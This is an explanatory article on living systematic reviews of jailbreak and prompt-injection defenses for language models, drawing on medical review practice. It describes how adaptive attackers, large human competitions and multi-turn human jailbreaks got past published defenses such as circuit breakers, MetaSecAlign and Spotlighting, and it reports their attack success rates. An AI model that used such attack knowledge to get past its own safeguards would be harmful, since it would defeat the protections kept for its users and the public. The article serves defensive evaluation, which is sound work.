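# Keeping Reviews of Jailbreak Defenses Up to Date

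## Jailbreak defenses, how they are tested, and what a living review is

A jailbreak is an input that causes a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to produce output its developer meant it to refuse. A jailbreak defense is any training method, filter, prompt or system design meant to prevent that. Researchers have published many defenses, and other researchers keep finding ways past them, so a survey of which defenses work can be out of date before it is published. Medicine has long had a slower version of this problem. Since 2014, medical researchers have been developing the living systematic review, a survey of the evidence that follows rules fixed in advance and that its authors keep updating after publication. A living review of jailbreak defenses would be a dated record of which defenses worked against which attacks, and under what conditions.

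### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's main user. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define them more formally in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security). An attacker takes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse and transforms it into a different prompt. The jailbreak succeeds if the model's response fulfills the intent of the original request. The response is not compared with the transformed prompt, because that prompt may look nothing like what the attacker wanted.

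In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. A user asks an assistant to summarize a web page or sort some email, and the material contains hidden instructions that turn the model against the user's wishes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks, in which the attacker defies the developer's intent, from prompt injections, in which the attacker defies the user's. Jailbreaks therefore mostly produce content that is dangerous to the public, while prompt injections leak a particular person's data, delete their files or send messages in their name.

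Many studies nevertheless cover both jailbreaking and prompt injection. Both attacks use only text, the same search methods find successful inputs for both, and some kinds of defense work against both. Terminology also varies. OWASP, a software security foundation, treats jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection, according to SC Media, and NIST uses the term "direct prompt injection" for some attacks by the user. A reviewer who searched only for the word "jailbreak" would miss relevant work.

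### The main families of defense

Safety training changes the model itself. Developers train it further on examples of refusal or on known attacks, so that it declines harmful requests without external safeguards. This adds little overhead when the model is in use but, as Xu and colleagues point out, developers have to repeat the training for every model.

Defending a model with instructions in the prompt takes far fewer resources. The operator of an application adds safety rules to the model's standing instructions, or marks which parts of the input come from an untrusted source. This works even on a rented model whose internals the operator cannot change, though its effectiveness depends heavily on the exact wording.

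Input and output filters are separate programs, often language models themselves, that check requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user, and block what looks harmful. NIST warns that attackers can target the filters too, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

System designs assume the model will sometimes fail, and they limit what can happen when it does. NIST advises treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application accordingly. For example, an assistant might be able to read email but not send it. Such limits help most against prompt injection but do little against jailbreaks, where the harm is the text the model produces.

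Some defenses don't fit these four families, such as those that monitor a model's internal activity or steer its choice of words as it writes. Commercial systems also often combine several kinds of defense. For this reason, *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a different survey under the same heading, allows several labels for a single defense. It covers 272 studies and was last updated in May 2026.

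### How researchers test a defense

A test needs a set of harmful requests, an attacker, a model with the defense switched on, and a judge. The requests often come from a public collection. The attacker, which may be a person or a program, tries to obtain the forbidden output for each of them. The judge, again a person or a model, decides whether each output counts as a success. The result is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tries that succeeded:

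$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{successes}}{\text{tries}}$$

"Tries" can mean individual attempts or whole requests, with several attempts allowed per request, and the two counts can give very different success rates. Testers usually run the same attacks without the defense as well, because a low success rate is little evidence that the defense works if the attacks rarely succeed without it.

Hong and colleagues argue that an ASR describes a combination of model, attack, defense, request set and judge, not the defense alone, so changing any one of these changes what the rate measures. They ran 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defense on a sample of 100 requests and had three automated judges score the outputs. Their results show that a low rate can mislead. Among the models they ran locally, 20.3% of requests got a harmful answer when asked plainly but not after an attack had rewritten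 them, compared with 4.2% for the models they reached through a company's public interface. In some cases the model could not understand the rewritten request, so a weak model can look safe for that reason alone.

A defense can also earn a perfect score by making the model useless, because no attack succeeds if every answer is bland and empty. A fair test therefore also measures performance on ordinary tasks. But Xu and colleagues compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 evaluated attacks by success rate alone.

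### Static tests and adaptive attacks

The choice of attacker matters most. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks made before the defense existed or without regard to it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or tunes the attack against the defense being tested.

Suppose a team tests a new defense on 100 harmful requests, with one ready-made attack for each. 60 of the attacks succeed without the defense and 2 succeed with it, so the team reports that its defense cuts the ASR from 60% to 2%. An adaptive attacker then studies how the defense works, makes up to 20 attempts at each request and revises the approach after every refusal. The attacker obtains the forbidden output for 70 of the requests, after 8 attempts on average, and gives up on the other 30 after 20 attempts each. The ASR is now 70% per request but only about 6% per attempt, because the attacker made 70 × 8 + 30 × 20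 = 1,160 attempts to get 70 successes.

Some of the rise from 2% to 70% comes from persistence. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed on roughly 33% of requests (1 − 0.98²⁰). The rest of the rise comes from adaptation. Researchers therefore also have to report the attack budget, meaning the queries, computing time or expert hours available to the attacker.

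Real figures vary in a similar way, though less dramatically. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tests a defense against prompt injection in medical AI systems on 100 cases. Attacks aimed at one known step of the defense succeeded in 3–14% of cases, compared with 19–52% when the defense was off. An attacker that rewrote its text after each answer, up to five times, succeeded in 27–35%, compared with 54–84% without the defense. The defense helped every time, but a single quoted failure rate for it could be as low as 3% or as high as 35%.

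*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that static tests provide a baseline, but that much academic work stops there and a real attacker who knows the defense will probably tune the attack to it. Fixed collections also age, because they consist of prompts that worked on earlier models. Some newer papers run both static and adaptive tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests its defense on static attacks and on six adaptive ones, and reports average attack success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on two small models under the adaptive attacks. Under the same adaptive attacks, the rates for an older defense, MetaSecAlign, were 12.5% and 5.00%. Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defenses in October 2025, including MetaSecAlign, and found that they were not robust. The setups differ, so these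 results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that the effort put into attacks called "adaptive" varies widely.

These problems are not unique to language models. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes an earlier case in machine learning, in which Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at a single conference. Seven of them only obscured the signal that automated attacks follow, and failed against attacks tailored to them. Tramèr and colleagues later did the same with thirteen more defenses and got the same outcome.

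### Systematic reviews and living reviews

Because results depend so much on the test conditions, a reader who picks a few papers can support almost any opinion of a defense. Medical researchers guard against such picking with systematic reviews. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) describe a systematic review as an attempt to collate all the evidence that fits criteria set beforehand, to answer a specific question. Their description appears in *Chapter I* of the handbook of Cochrane, a nonprofit network that prepares reviews of health research. Reviewers write down their methods in a protocol before they begin, so that the results they find cannot influence the methods unnoticed.

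The reviewers first set a question, such as whether e-cigarettes help people stop smoking. They search several databases, record their search terms, and select the studies that meet their criteria, usually with two people screening independently. They then appraise each study for risk of bias, the likelihood that its design or reporting distorted its result. Finally, they synthesize the remaining studies. If the studies are similar enough, they use a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average of the results; otherwise they compare the findings in a structured way. They also rate how certain the conclusion is.

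A full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol, according to Cumpston and colleagues. Elliott, Turner and colleagues (2014) reported in *Living Systematic Reviews* that more than a year commonly passes between a review's search date, the last day whose evidence it covers, and its publication. In one analysis, the median time from a study's publication to its appearance in a review ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 years, depending on the topic. Two years after publication, 23% of the reviews that had not been updated lacked evidence that would substantively change their conclusions.

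Elliott and colleagues proposed the living systematic review as a remedy. The usual definition, which *Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews* repeats, is a systematic review "that is continually updated" as relevant new evidence becomes available. The stages stay the same, and four things around them change:

- The review becomes a persistent online document with numbered versions.
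- Searching and appraisal go on continuously, at a moderate pace, where a conventional review takes one intense effort.
- The team has to survive the departure of its members over the years.
- The statistics have to allow for repeated looks at growing data, because each fresh significance test is another chance of a false positive.

*Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) describes how a Cochrane team keeps its review of e-cigarettes up to date. The team searches for new studies on the first working day of each month and screens the results within a week. They then ask whether the evidence gathered since the last version would change a conclusion or its certainty. They start a full update only if it would, or if a study covers something new that matters to decision makers. Thirty of these monthly searches led to three full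 updates.

In *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature*, Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues (2026) explain that a living review involves continuous surveillance of the literature, unlike a review that is revised only now and then. However, they cite a mapping of the field in which more than half of the reviews labeled as living had never been updated.

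### Patients and adversaries

Publishing a jailbreak defense can make it less effective, because the paper explains how the defense works and attackers can read it. Publishing a trial of a blood-pressure drug doesn't change how well the drug works. The layered defense in *TriShieldRAG*, designed for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, failed against an attacker who "has simply read the specification". scriptjunkie's blog post *Human Adversaries* (2016) groups information security with war and football, where opponents follow public discussion and plan around the defenses they expect. It groups the fight against polio with bridge-building, where this doesn't happen.

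Medicine's closest parallel to jailbreak defenses is the treatment of drug-resistant infections, and the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* is a well-documented case. *Update on the first-line treatment for Helicobacter pylori infection* reports pooled results from 20 studies with 1,975 patients, in which the standard three-drug treatment cured 88% of infections with strains sensitive to the antibiotic clarithromycin and 18% of those with resistant strains. In Japan, the resistant share rose from 2% in 1996 to about 30% in 2004. If the two cure rates held steady, the overall rate would have dropped from about 87% to 67% (0.70 × 88 + 0.30 × 18) with no change in the drugs. An old trial of this treatment can therefore be sound and still be a poor guide to current treatment. With COVID-19, the effectiveness of some antibody treatments shifted faster, as new variants of the virus spread.

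So medicine already has reason to attach a date and a place to some of its conclusions, and European guidance on *H. pylori* came to depend on the local level of resistance. A review of defenses can do the same. It also has a further reason, because companies revise the defended models they host. Hong and colleagues treat every result on a hosted model as a measurement tied to its date.

The parallel with antibiotic resistance is weaker for causes. *Helicobacter pylori Eradication Therapies in the Era of Increasing Antibiotic Resistance* attributes the resistance mainly to wide use of clarithromycin against other infections. Bacteria adapt by selection over years, and trial reports don't contribute to this process. But an attacker can use a description of a jailbreak defense to start working against it the day the description appears.

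The comparison with drug resistance also weakens because nobody can sample attackers the way doctors sample strains. Doctors can estimate how many strains in a region are resistant and calculate an average cure rate that helps predict the next patient's outcome. The attacks in a paper are only those the researchers thought of and had the resources to run, and a real attacker who fails with one method can switch to another. Nasr and colleagues therefore argue that a defense should be judged against the strongest attacker, one who adapts to it without an artificial limit on computing power. By that standard, an average over published tests can be badly misleading, because nine weak attacks that fail don't offset a strong one that succeeds.

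## How a review of 88 defense studies fell behind the evidence

Barcha Correia, Achjian and colleagues (2026) posted *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* on 29 January 2026. The review covers 88 studies and lists the success rates reported in those studies. For a defense called circuit breakers, it gives an attack success rate of 2%. About three months before the review was posted, Nasr and colleagues had attacked the same defense and reached 100%. The review cites neither that result nor a similar finding that had been public since August 2024.

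### How the reviewers built their catalogue

The reviewers searched Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed publications, for works whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for language models with "prompt injection" or a form of the word "jailbreak". The search returned 217 works. They then added the academic works, some of them preprints, that NIST cites in its chapters on mitigation, which brought the pool to 250.

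A study qualified if it proposed, built and benchmarked a defense for models that take in and produce text, and if it was in English and free to read. Seventy-one studies qualified and 179 did not, 154 of them because they did not propose and benchmark a defense. The reviewers then added 17 studies by hand to cover important strategies that the first set had missed. They say the resulting 88 were available as of August 2025, but two of the preprints they added by hand date from September and October.

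The catalogue fills seven tables in an appendix. Ten of the 88 rows cover attacks and other tools for testing models, and three cover watermarking, which marks a model's text so that software can recognize it later. The other 75 cover defenses. For most of these, the tables give a success rate on a named model with the defense on, and usually with it off too. Where a study reported several results, the figure may be an average.

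Barcha Correia and colleagues don't describe appraising the quality of each study. They did notice that many authors don't make clear whether a person or a model judged the outputs, or whether the attack prompts were synthetic. They ask future authors to report both, along with how often a defense blocks harmless requests, but they did not rate the 88 studies on these points. Their guidelines also don't include testing against an attacker who adapts to the defense. Twenty-five of the studies relied on the same automated attack from 2023, or on the set of harmful requests published with it.

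The reviewers write that comparing results across such varied studies "is no easy task" and call this the most relevant limitation of their work. For example, three of the studies appear to use the same model, requests, attack and metric, but their attack success rates differ even without any defense because they used different portions of the data, model variants and settings. One of the review's stated aims was to catalogue reported results, and it does this well. A developer can quickly find out which defenses exist, which have public code and which work without access to a model's internals.

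The reviewers also suggest that a developer could use the catalogue to choose a defense by finding out which strategies are effective for a given model. They conclude that a combination of safety training, prompt instructions and filters "tends to be highly effective". Both the suggestion and the conclusion depend on the reported success rates being roughly right.

### Twelve defenses re-tested

Nasr and colleagues tested whether rates of this kind hold up against a determined attacker. They chose twelve defenses to cover a wide range of techniques. Three use instructions in the prompt, three use training, four use filters, and two use a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. For each defense, they picked the attack they thought most likely to succeed, choosing from three kinds of automated optimization and a competition for human attackers.

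Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but on re-test the rate was above 90% for most of the twelve defenses. For MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist prompt injection, the rate rose from a reported 2% on a static benchmark to 96% under the adaptive attack. An attack on RPO, which optimizes a protective prompt, succeeded 98% of the time. The most resistant defense was a filter called PIGuard, at 71%, but switching it on reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from about 74% to 39%.

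The results also depended on the underlying model. To test the defenses against prompt injection in AI agents, Nasr and colleagues ran an automated search on four models, with up to 800 queries per scenario. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defense, the search succeeded in every scenario and typically needed 13 queries. On GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defense and in 47–81% with one of the seven defenses. The researchers expect more queries to raise these figures too, but they did not test this.

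Other researchers have since found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports that, on one small model, the strongest static attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On a second small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MetaSecAlign and MELON (one of the two defenses with a hidden check) had low attack success rates in static tests, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded up to 50% of the time. A review should therefore not assume that "above 90%" applies to every defense tested only with static attacks.

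### People against automated search

The human competition had over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired an ordinary task for an AI agent with a malicious one, and participants had to get the agent to carry out the malicious task. They beat every challenge without knowing whether a defense was switched on.

The automated search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios where the researchers could compare it with people, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This comparison favors the people because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario independently, while the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. It's fair to conclude that a large crowd finds breaks that a single automated run misses, but not that a typical person does better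 than the search.

Success rates per attempt again differed widely from success rates per task. In the MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the defense, compared with 0.4% with it. People still broke MELON, though by this count it looks like a strong defense on that model. The rates per submission are also noisy because participants differed in skill and effort. Spotlighting is a defense that helps a model tell outside text from instructions, but 43.7% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with it, compared with 28.8% without it.

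### Where the catalogue and the re-test overlap

Only two of the twelve defenses appear in the review's tables:

| Defense | Original study | ASR in the catalogue (January 2026), without → with the defense | ASR on re-test (October 2025), with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | June 2024 | 39% → 2% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | March 2024 | 26.3% → 1% | 99% on three models, 47% on a fourth |

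The match is closest for circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful output. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), the original study, reports slightly different averages from the catalogue in its main results table, 38.1% without the defense and 3.8% with it, over nine attacks and a condition with no attack. With the defense in place, the most successful of the nine attacks reached only 9.6%. Nasr and colleagues took their harmful requests from the same collection, HarmBench. Their automated attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts at each request and learned from the results.

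For Spotlighting the comparison is looser. The defense comes in three variants, and the catalogue doesn't specify which one its 1% belongs to. Nasr and colleagues describe a variant that marks text with special symbols, while in the original study, encoding the outside text worked best. The catalogue's figure also comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the re-test used Gemini 2.5 Pro, where even static attacks succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it. Part of the gap between 1% and 99% therefore comes from the change of model and tasks rather than from adaptive attackers.

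A third defense in the catalogue, Self-Reminder, closely resembles Prompt Sandwiching, which Nasr and colleagues broke. Self-Reminder places ethical instructions before and after the user's message to stop jailbreaks, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside text to stop prompt injections. Because the two target different attacks, it would be a mistake to count the re-test as a break of Self-Reminder.

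The re-test offers no direct evidence about the other 73 defenses. The twelve were not a random sample, so nobody can infer from them what share of the catalogue would fail. One entry, CaMeL, may well hold up. It is a system design that plans an agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted text, and the catalogue lists its success rate as 0%. Nasr and colleagues left it out because their attack would have been bound to fail in most of their scenarios, and they add that such designs suit only a limited range of tasks. Their reason for leaving it out is technical, but a careful reviewer would note that five of them had also helped to develop CaMeL. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) set out a protocol for testing CaMeL and similar designs against an attacker who knows their rules. It left open whether they would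 withstand a strong attack of this kind.

### An outdated review and an uncritical one

Two separate failures put the 2% for circuit breakers into a review in January 2026, and they need different remedies.

One reason the review fell behind is that the reviewers posted it about five months after the date they give for their evidence. That is quick by medical standards, but the re-test by Nasr and colleagues still came out in between. The longer the delay, the more likely it is that someone will publish a break of a defense before the review appears. A last check for new results before posting could have caught the re-test. The reviewers did look at some literature from that autumn, since they added a preprint from the same month.

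The other failure is taking reported figures at face value, which an earlier re-test shows can mislead even an up-to-date review. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced people to attack defended models over several turns of conversation. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, and each person had at most 30 minutes per request. The catalogue lists two of the defenses, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, with attack success rates of 2% and 2.5%. A third catalogue entry, RMU, which removes hazardous knowledge from a model, was tested separately on 43 biology questions.

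Against the three open defenses in the main test, the human attackers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Against RMU, it was 25.6 points higher. The human attackers also reached a 70.4% success rate against Cygnet, which combines circuit breakers with related methods. Zou and colleagues had reported 0% for Cygnet in all but one of their ten test conditions. A successful attack on circuit breakers took 13.9 minutes on average. Li and colleagues warn that their human and automated tests differed in setup, so the exact gaps deserve some caution, but they are too large to ignore when judging these defenses.

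This study had been public for a year when the review's evidence period ended, so delay can't explain why it is missing. The choice of database may be part of the reason, because Scopus covers few preprints. But the study would have failed the reviewers' criteria anyway, because it doesn't propose a defense. The re-test by Nasr and colleagues would have failed for the same reason. The reviewers included three papers on attacks, but only because many of the defense studies had used those attacks as benchmarks.

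Searching more often would therefore still have left the catalogue misleading. If the reviewers had repeated their search every month under the same criteria, they would have kept adding new defenses, each with the success rate its developers reported, and kept leaving out the studies that broke the old ones.

Suppose instead that the reviewers had published on the last day of August 2025, with no delay, but had included re-tests and appraised each study. They could not have known about the 100% result from October, but they would have known that circuit breakers had resisted a range of published attacks and had failed against skilled people in longer conversations. They could also have seen that the original paper mostly used attacks from earlier work and did not report a long, intensive attempt to break this defense. A reasonable verdict would have been that circuit breakers stop many ready-made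 attacks but that nobody should rely on them against a determined attacker. The October result would have made that verdict more certain.

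## Deciding whether to run a living review and writing its protocol

Reviewers needed better criteria, rather than continual updating, to judge circuit breakers correctly in August 2025. A team planning a review of jailbreak defenses therefore has to decide whether a living review is worth years of steady work, which most teams that start one don't keep up.

### When a living review is worth the work

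Butler and colleagues recommend a living review when the question matters to decision-makers, the evidence is uncertain, and new evidence is likely to change how certain the answer is. Some jailbreak defenses meet all three conditions and others don't, so a team should check each defense separately.

The question matters most for defenses that someone can choose to use. For example, a company that runs a chatbot has to decide whether to filter its output and how far to trust the filter. The question matters much less for a training method that nobody has applied to a model in public use.

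Evidence about a defense is most uncertain, and a new study can change the verdict most, when only the defense's own developers have tested it. For example, Nasr and colleagues re-tested MetaSecAlign and overturned the low attack success rate reported for it. By contrast, skilled people and an automated attacker have both already beaten circuit breakers, so a third break would barely change the verdict, and searching for one every month would waste time.

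Medical reviewers can partly predict when new evidence will arrive. Butler and colleagues follow ongoing trials through public registries and write to the investigators when a trial is due to finish. Researchers who attack jailbreak defenses seldom announce their tests beforehand, so a review team can estimate how often breaks appear but not when the next one will. This is a reason to search at short, regular intervals.

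The three conditions don't cover whether the team can do the work. Natarajan and colleagues describe a set of criteria, developed for reviews of COVID-19 vaccines in Germany, that also includes having enough people to run the review and ways to get the results to readers. A team that can't meet these two criteria should choose something smaller than a living review, even if the topic is ideal for one.

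### Smaller alternatives

The simplest alternative to a living review is a one-off review with its search date printed prominently. It suits a question whose answer new evidence is unlikely to change, such as whether a defense that several teams have already broken can stop a determined attacker.

A yearly edition suits a broad survey. If each edition takes five months from search to publication, as the January 2026 catalogue did, readers will be using evidence between 5 and 17 months old. A protocol can limit this delay. The protocol for a living review of an eye disease, *Comparative effects of treatments for geographic atrophy secondary to age-related macular degeneration*, requires the last search to be no more than three months old at publication. Under that rule, the catalogue's reviewers would have had to search again before publishing.

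A third option is a living review that covers only a few questions. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) does this for the effects of generative AI on learning mathematics. Its four researchers planned a new version every two months, and published the first in January 2026 and the sixth in November. The sixth version includes 37 studies and gives the dates of the last search and the next one. The record covers less than a year, but it suggests that a small team can keep up with a fast-moving field if the question is narrow.

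For most teams, the best choice is probably to keep a living review of the few jailbreak defenses that people rely on and whose verdicts are still uncertain, and to cover the rest in a yearly edition.

### How the e-cigarette review is organized

Cochrane first published its review of e-cigarettes for quitting smoking in 2014 and turned it into a living review in 2020. It is a useful model because Butler and colleagues have kept it going and described their routine in detail.

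A core team of three researchers meets every week to keep the monthly searches and screening on schedule. The full group of authors meets every six to nine months and considers whether the review still needs to be living. The searches run automatically, so holidays don't delay them. An information specialist updates the search terms as new words for the devices come into use. Every month, two people independently extract the data from each new study, even if no full update is due, so that a backlog doesn't build up.

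The team also asks readers what they need. A survey at the launch drew 394 responses. Later feedback led the team to add an outcome: how many people were still using e-cigarettes after six months or longer. The team announced the change before making it, so readers could see that the results hadn't prompted it. The charity Cancer Research UK funds the review.

The review team had added 54 studies by the November 2025 version and was still searching monthly in July 2026, according to *Can electronic cigarettes (EC) help people stop smoking*, a briefing from the University of Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine. The searches from April 2025 to June 2026 found seven new studies, or about one every two months. A review of jailbreak defenses would have to handle many more, since the survey by Hong and colleagues already covers 272.

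But full versions have become slower. The team aims to publish within three months of the search that triggers an update, but the November 2025 version covered evidence only up to 1 March 2025. The next version appeared on 26 August 2026, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* (2026). Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking* gives its search date as 1 January, nearly eight months earlier. Readers who want newer evidence have to check the monthly search results, which the team posts separately. For jailbreak defenses, where eight months is a long time, these monthly results would matter more than the full versions.

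### Why most living reviews stall

De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, examined 25 living reviews in June 2023. Thirteen had never been updated, eight had been updated once, and only four had been updated more than once, although there were plenty of new studies. Sixteen of the reviews covered treatment or prevention and were still officially living. These accounted for 118 relevant trials but were missing another 119 that looked eligible.

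These reviews may have stalled more often than most because interest in COVID-19 faded as the pandemic eased. But De Silva and colleagues also cite a study of 213 living reviews on all topics, of which only 38% had ever been updated.

The researchers interviewed six authors who had worked on 14 of the COVID-19 reviews. Some had lost their funding, and others had gone back to their normal jobs and no longer had time. The journal also slowed down: within three months of submission, it published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 but none of the 13 submitted later. Screening was also a burden, especially for reviews of diagnostic tests, where weak studies accumulated faster than good ones. One team retired its review because new studies repeated earlier work without improving the answer.

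A team reviewing jailbreak defenses can avoid journal delays by publishing on its own website. Weak studies are harder to avoid, because many papers propose a new defense and report only a static test of it. Staff turnover is also likely to be a problem, as in any project that lasts for years.

Readers can't easily tell when a living review has stalled. Natarajan and colleagues cite a survey of 76 living reviews in which 42% of those with a fixed schedule had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update. None of the 76 had a notice saying that updates had stopped.

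### From the clinical question to the record entry

Medical reviewers divide a question into four parts: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. *Efficacy, safety and policy implications of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's disease* (Kim, Oda and colleagues, 2026) defines each part precisely. The population is adults with Alzheimer's disease, mainly in its early stages. The intervention is any antibody drug that targets amyloid, a protein involved in the disease, and the comparison is a placebo, standard care or another drug. The outcomes include thinking, daily functioning and serious side effects, measured as close as possible to 18 months after treatment starts.

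In a review of jailbreak defenses, the population is the model and the set of harmful requests. The intervention is the defense, and the comparison is the same model under the same attack with the defense off. The main outcome is the attack success rate, but the outcomes should also include the defense's effect on ordinary use.

The attacker doesn't fit into any of the format's four parts. A disease is described along with the patient, but an attacker is a separate person who can study the defense before choosing an attack. The format needs a fifth part for the attacker's access, knowledge and budget. It also needs a date, because companies change the models they host.

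Kim and colleagues also decide in advance which dose to use when a trial tested several, so that nobody can pick the one with the best result. Studies of jailbreak defenses often report several attacks, which allows the same kind of selection. The safest rule is to make a separate entry for each class of attacker, because an average can hide the one attack that worked.

The table shows a complete entry for the invented defense from the first section, which an adaptive attacker beat on 70 of 100 requests. All names and figures are made up.

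| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model A, version of 3 March 2026, default settings, used through the company's public interface |
| Harmful requests | 100 requests from public collection R, version 2 |
| Defense | Filter F, version 1.2, checking both requests and answers, default threshold |
| Class of attacker | One experienced person, adapting to the defense |
| Access and knowledge | Sends messages as an ordinary user and sees only the replies; has read the paper that describes the filter |
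| Attack budget | Up to 20 attempts per request; 1,160 attempts and 58 hours used in total |
| Judge | A language model, with two people checking every output it counted as a success |
| Result with the defense | 70 of 100 requests; 70 of 1,160 attempts |
| Result without the defense | 90 of 100 requests, same attacker and budget |
| Effect on ordinary use | Filter blocks 6 of 200 harmless requests; the model alone refuses 1 |
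| Date of test | 16–27 March 2026 |
| Source | Preprint by an independent team, posted 20 April 2026; found in the search of 1 May |

The static test of the same filter, in which 2 of 100 ready-made attacks succeeded, gets its own entry. The attacker in that test knew nothing about the filter and was allowed one attempt per request.

Suppose a second team tests Filter F in September 2026 and succeeds on only 30 of 100 requests. A reader will need three of the fields to find out whether the filter has improved.

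If the March entry named the model only as "Model A", the company might have changed the model in between without the reader knowing. A change of model can easily produce a large gap in results, as Nasr and colleagues found between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini. If the company has since withdrawn the March version, nobody can repeat the test to check.

The attacker's access matters for a similar reason. A team with its own copy of the filter can test attacks on it without limit, which an ordinary user can't do. If the March attacker had a copy and the September attacker didn't, the lower rate may reflect only that difference in access. Without this field, a company that keeps its filter private also can't tell whether the 70% applies to it.

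The number of attempts per request could explain the whole difference. The 70% from March took up to 20 attempts. If the September team made only 5, its 30% may be no better. If entries also included which attempt succeeded on each request, reviewers could count the March successes that came within 5 attempts and compare the two results fairly.

Authors don't always report these details, which become harder to recover over time. Vints, Gökçe and colleagues (2023) plan, in *Myokines as mediators of exercise-induced cognitive changes in older adults*, to ask a study's investigators for missing information and mark it as unavailable if they get no answer within a month. The same rule would work here, because a visible gap in an entry is better than a reviewer's guess.

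### What the protocol has to fix

*Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)* (Akl, Khabsa and colleagues, 2024) provides a reporting checklist for living reviews, much of which also applies to their protocols. A protocol should justify the living format, give a search schedule for each source, and set the timing of the later steps, from screening to publication. It should also explain how the review will end or state that no end is planned. Butler and colleagues add that the methods should be public before the work begins.

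The protocol's scope should include a rule for choosing defenses, such as covering any that a company sells or uses in a public product. It also has to include studies that attack an existing defense without proposing a new one, since the January 2026 catalogue excluded these. Siafis, McCutcheon and colleagues (2023), in *Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonists for psychosis*, start with narrow criteria and plan to widen them in later versions. This order is sensible because a team learns how much work the review involves before taking on more.

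Search intervals in medicine vary with the pace of the field. Siafis and colleagues check for new evidence every three months, while Kim and colleagues and Vints and colleagues search every six. A review of jailbreak defenses that searched every six months could miss a break for that long. Monthly searches are better and add little work, because the team screens the same records in smaller batches.

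The protocol also sets the update triggers, so that the team can't decide case by case whether an inconvenient result counts.

To staff a living review, a team needs to estimate the hours it will take. Natarajan and colleagues cite an evaluation of pilot living reviews in which teams screened between 3 and 300 records a month, and authors spent from 5 minutes to 32 hours. This range is so wide that a new team has to work out its own figure. The table estimates the hours for a search that returns 300 records a month. The times per task and the numbers of papers are assumptions that a team should replace after a trial month.

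| Monthly task | Hours, broad review | Hours, a few questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two people screen 300 titles and abstracts, 2 minutes each | 20 | 20 |
| Two people check full papers, 15 minutes each | 15 (30 papers) | 5 (10 papers) |
| Two people extract and appraise studies, 2 hours each | 32 (8 studies) | 8 (2 studies) |
| Three people meet for an hour, four times | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 79 | 45 |

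The broad review takes about half of a full-time job, not counting full updates. Narrowing the questions saves 34 hours, all of them on reading and appraising papers. Screening takes just as long because the search returns the same records. Language models may be able to do part of the screening.

The protocol should also name the funding and promise a living period no longer than the funding lasts. When grants ran out, some of the COVID-19 teams continued on their own institutions' money, but they then had to balance the reviews against their other work. Vints and colleagues commit to a living period of at least five years and name one author as manager. An author who leaves tries to find a replacement, and if that fails, the remaining authors choose one.

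### When to stop

*Proposed triggers for retiring a living systematic review* (Schunemann, 2023) gives four reasons to end living mode: the evidence has become conclusive for the outcomes that decisions depend on, the question no longer matters much to the people deciding, no more studies are expected, or the team has run out of resources. Only 6 of the 25 COVID-19 reviews gave criteria for leaving living mode.

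A Cochrane review of delayed antibiotic prescriptions stopped being a living review for the first reason. It examined what happens when doctors give patients with respiratory infections a prescription but advise them to wait to see whether they recover without it. The team searched monthly from May 2017. Butler and colleagues report that the review left living mode in August 2022 because the evidence had become reasonably certain.

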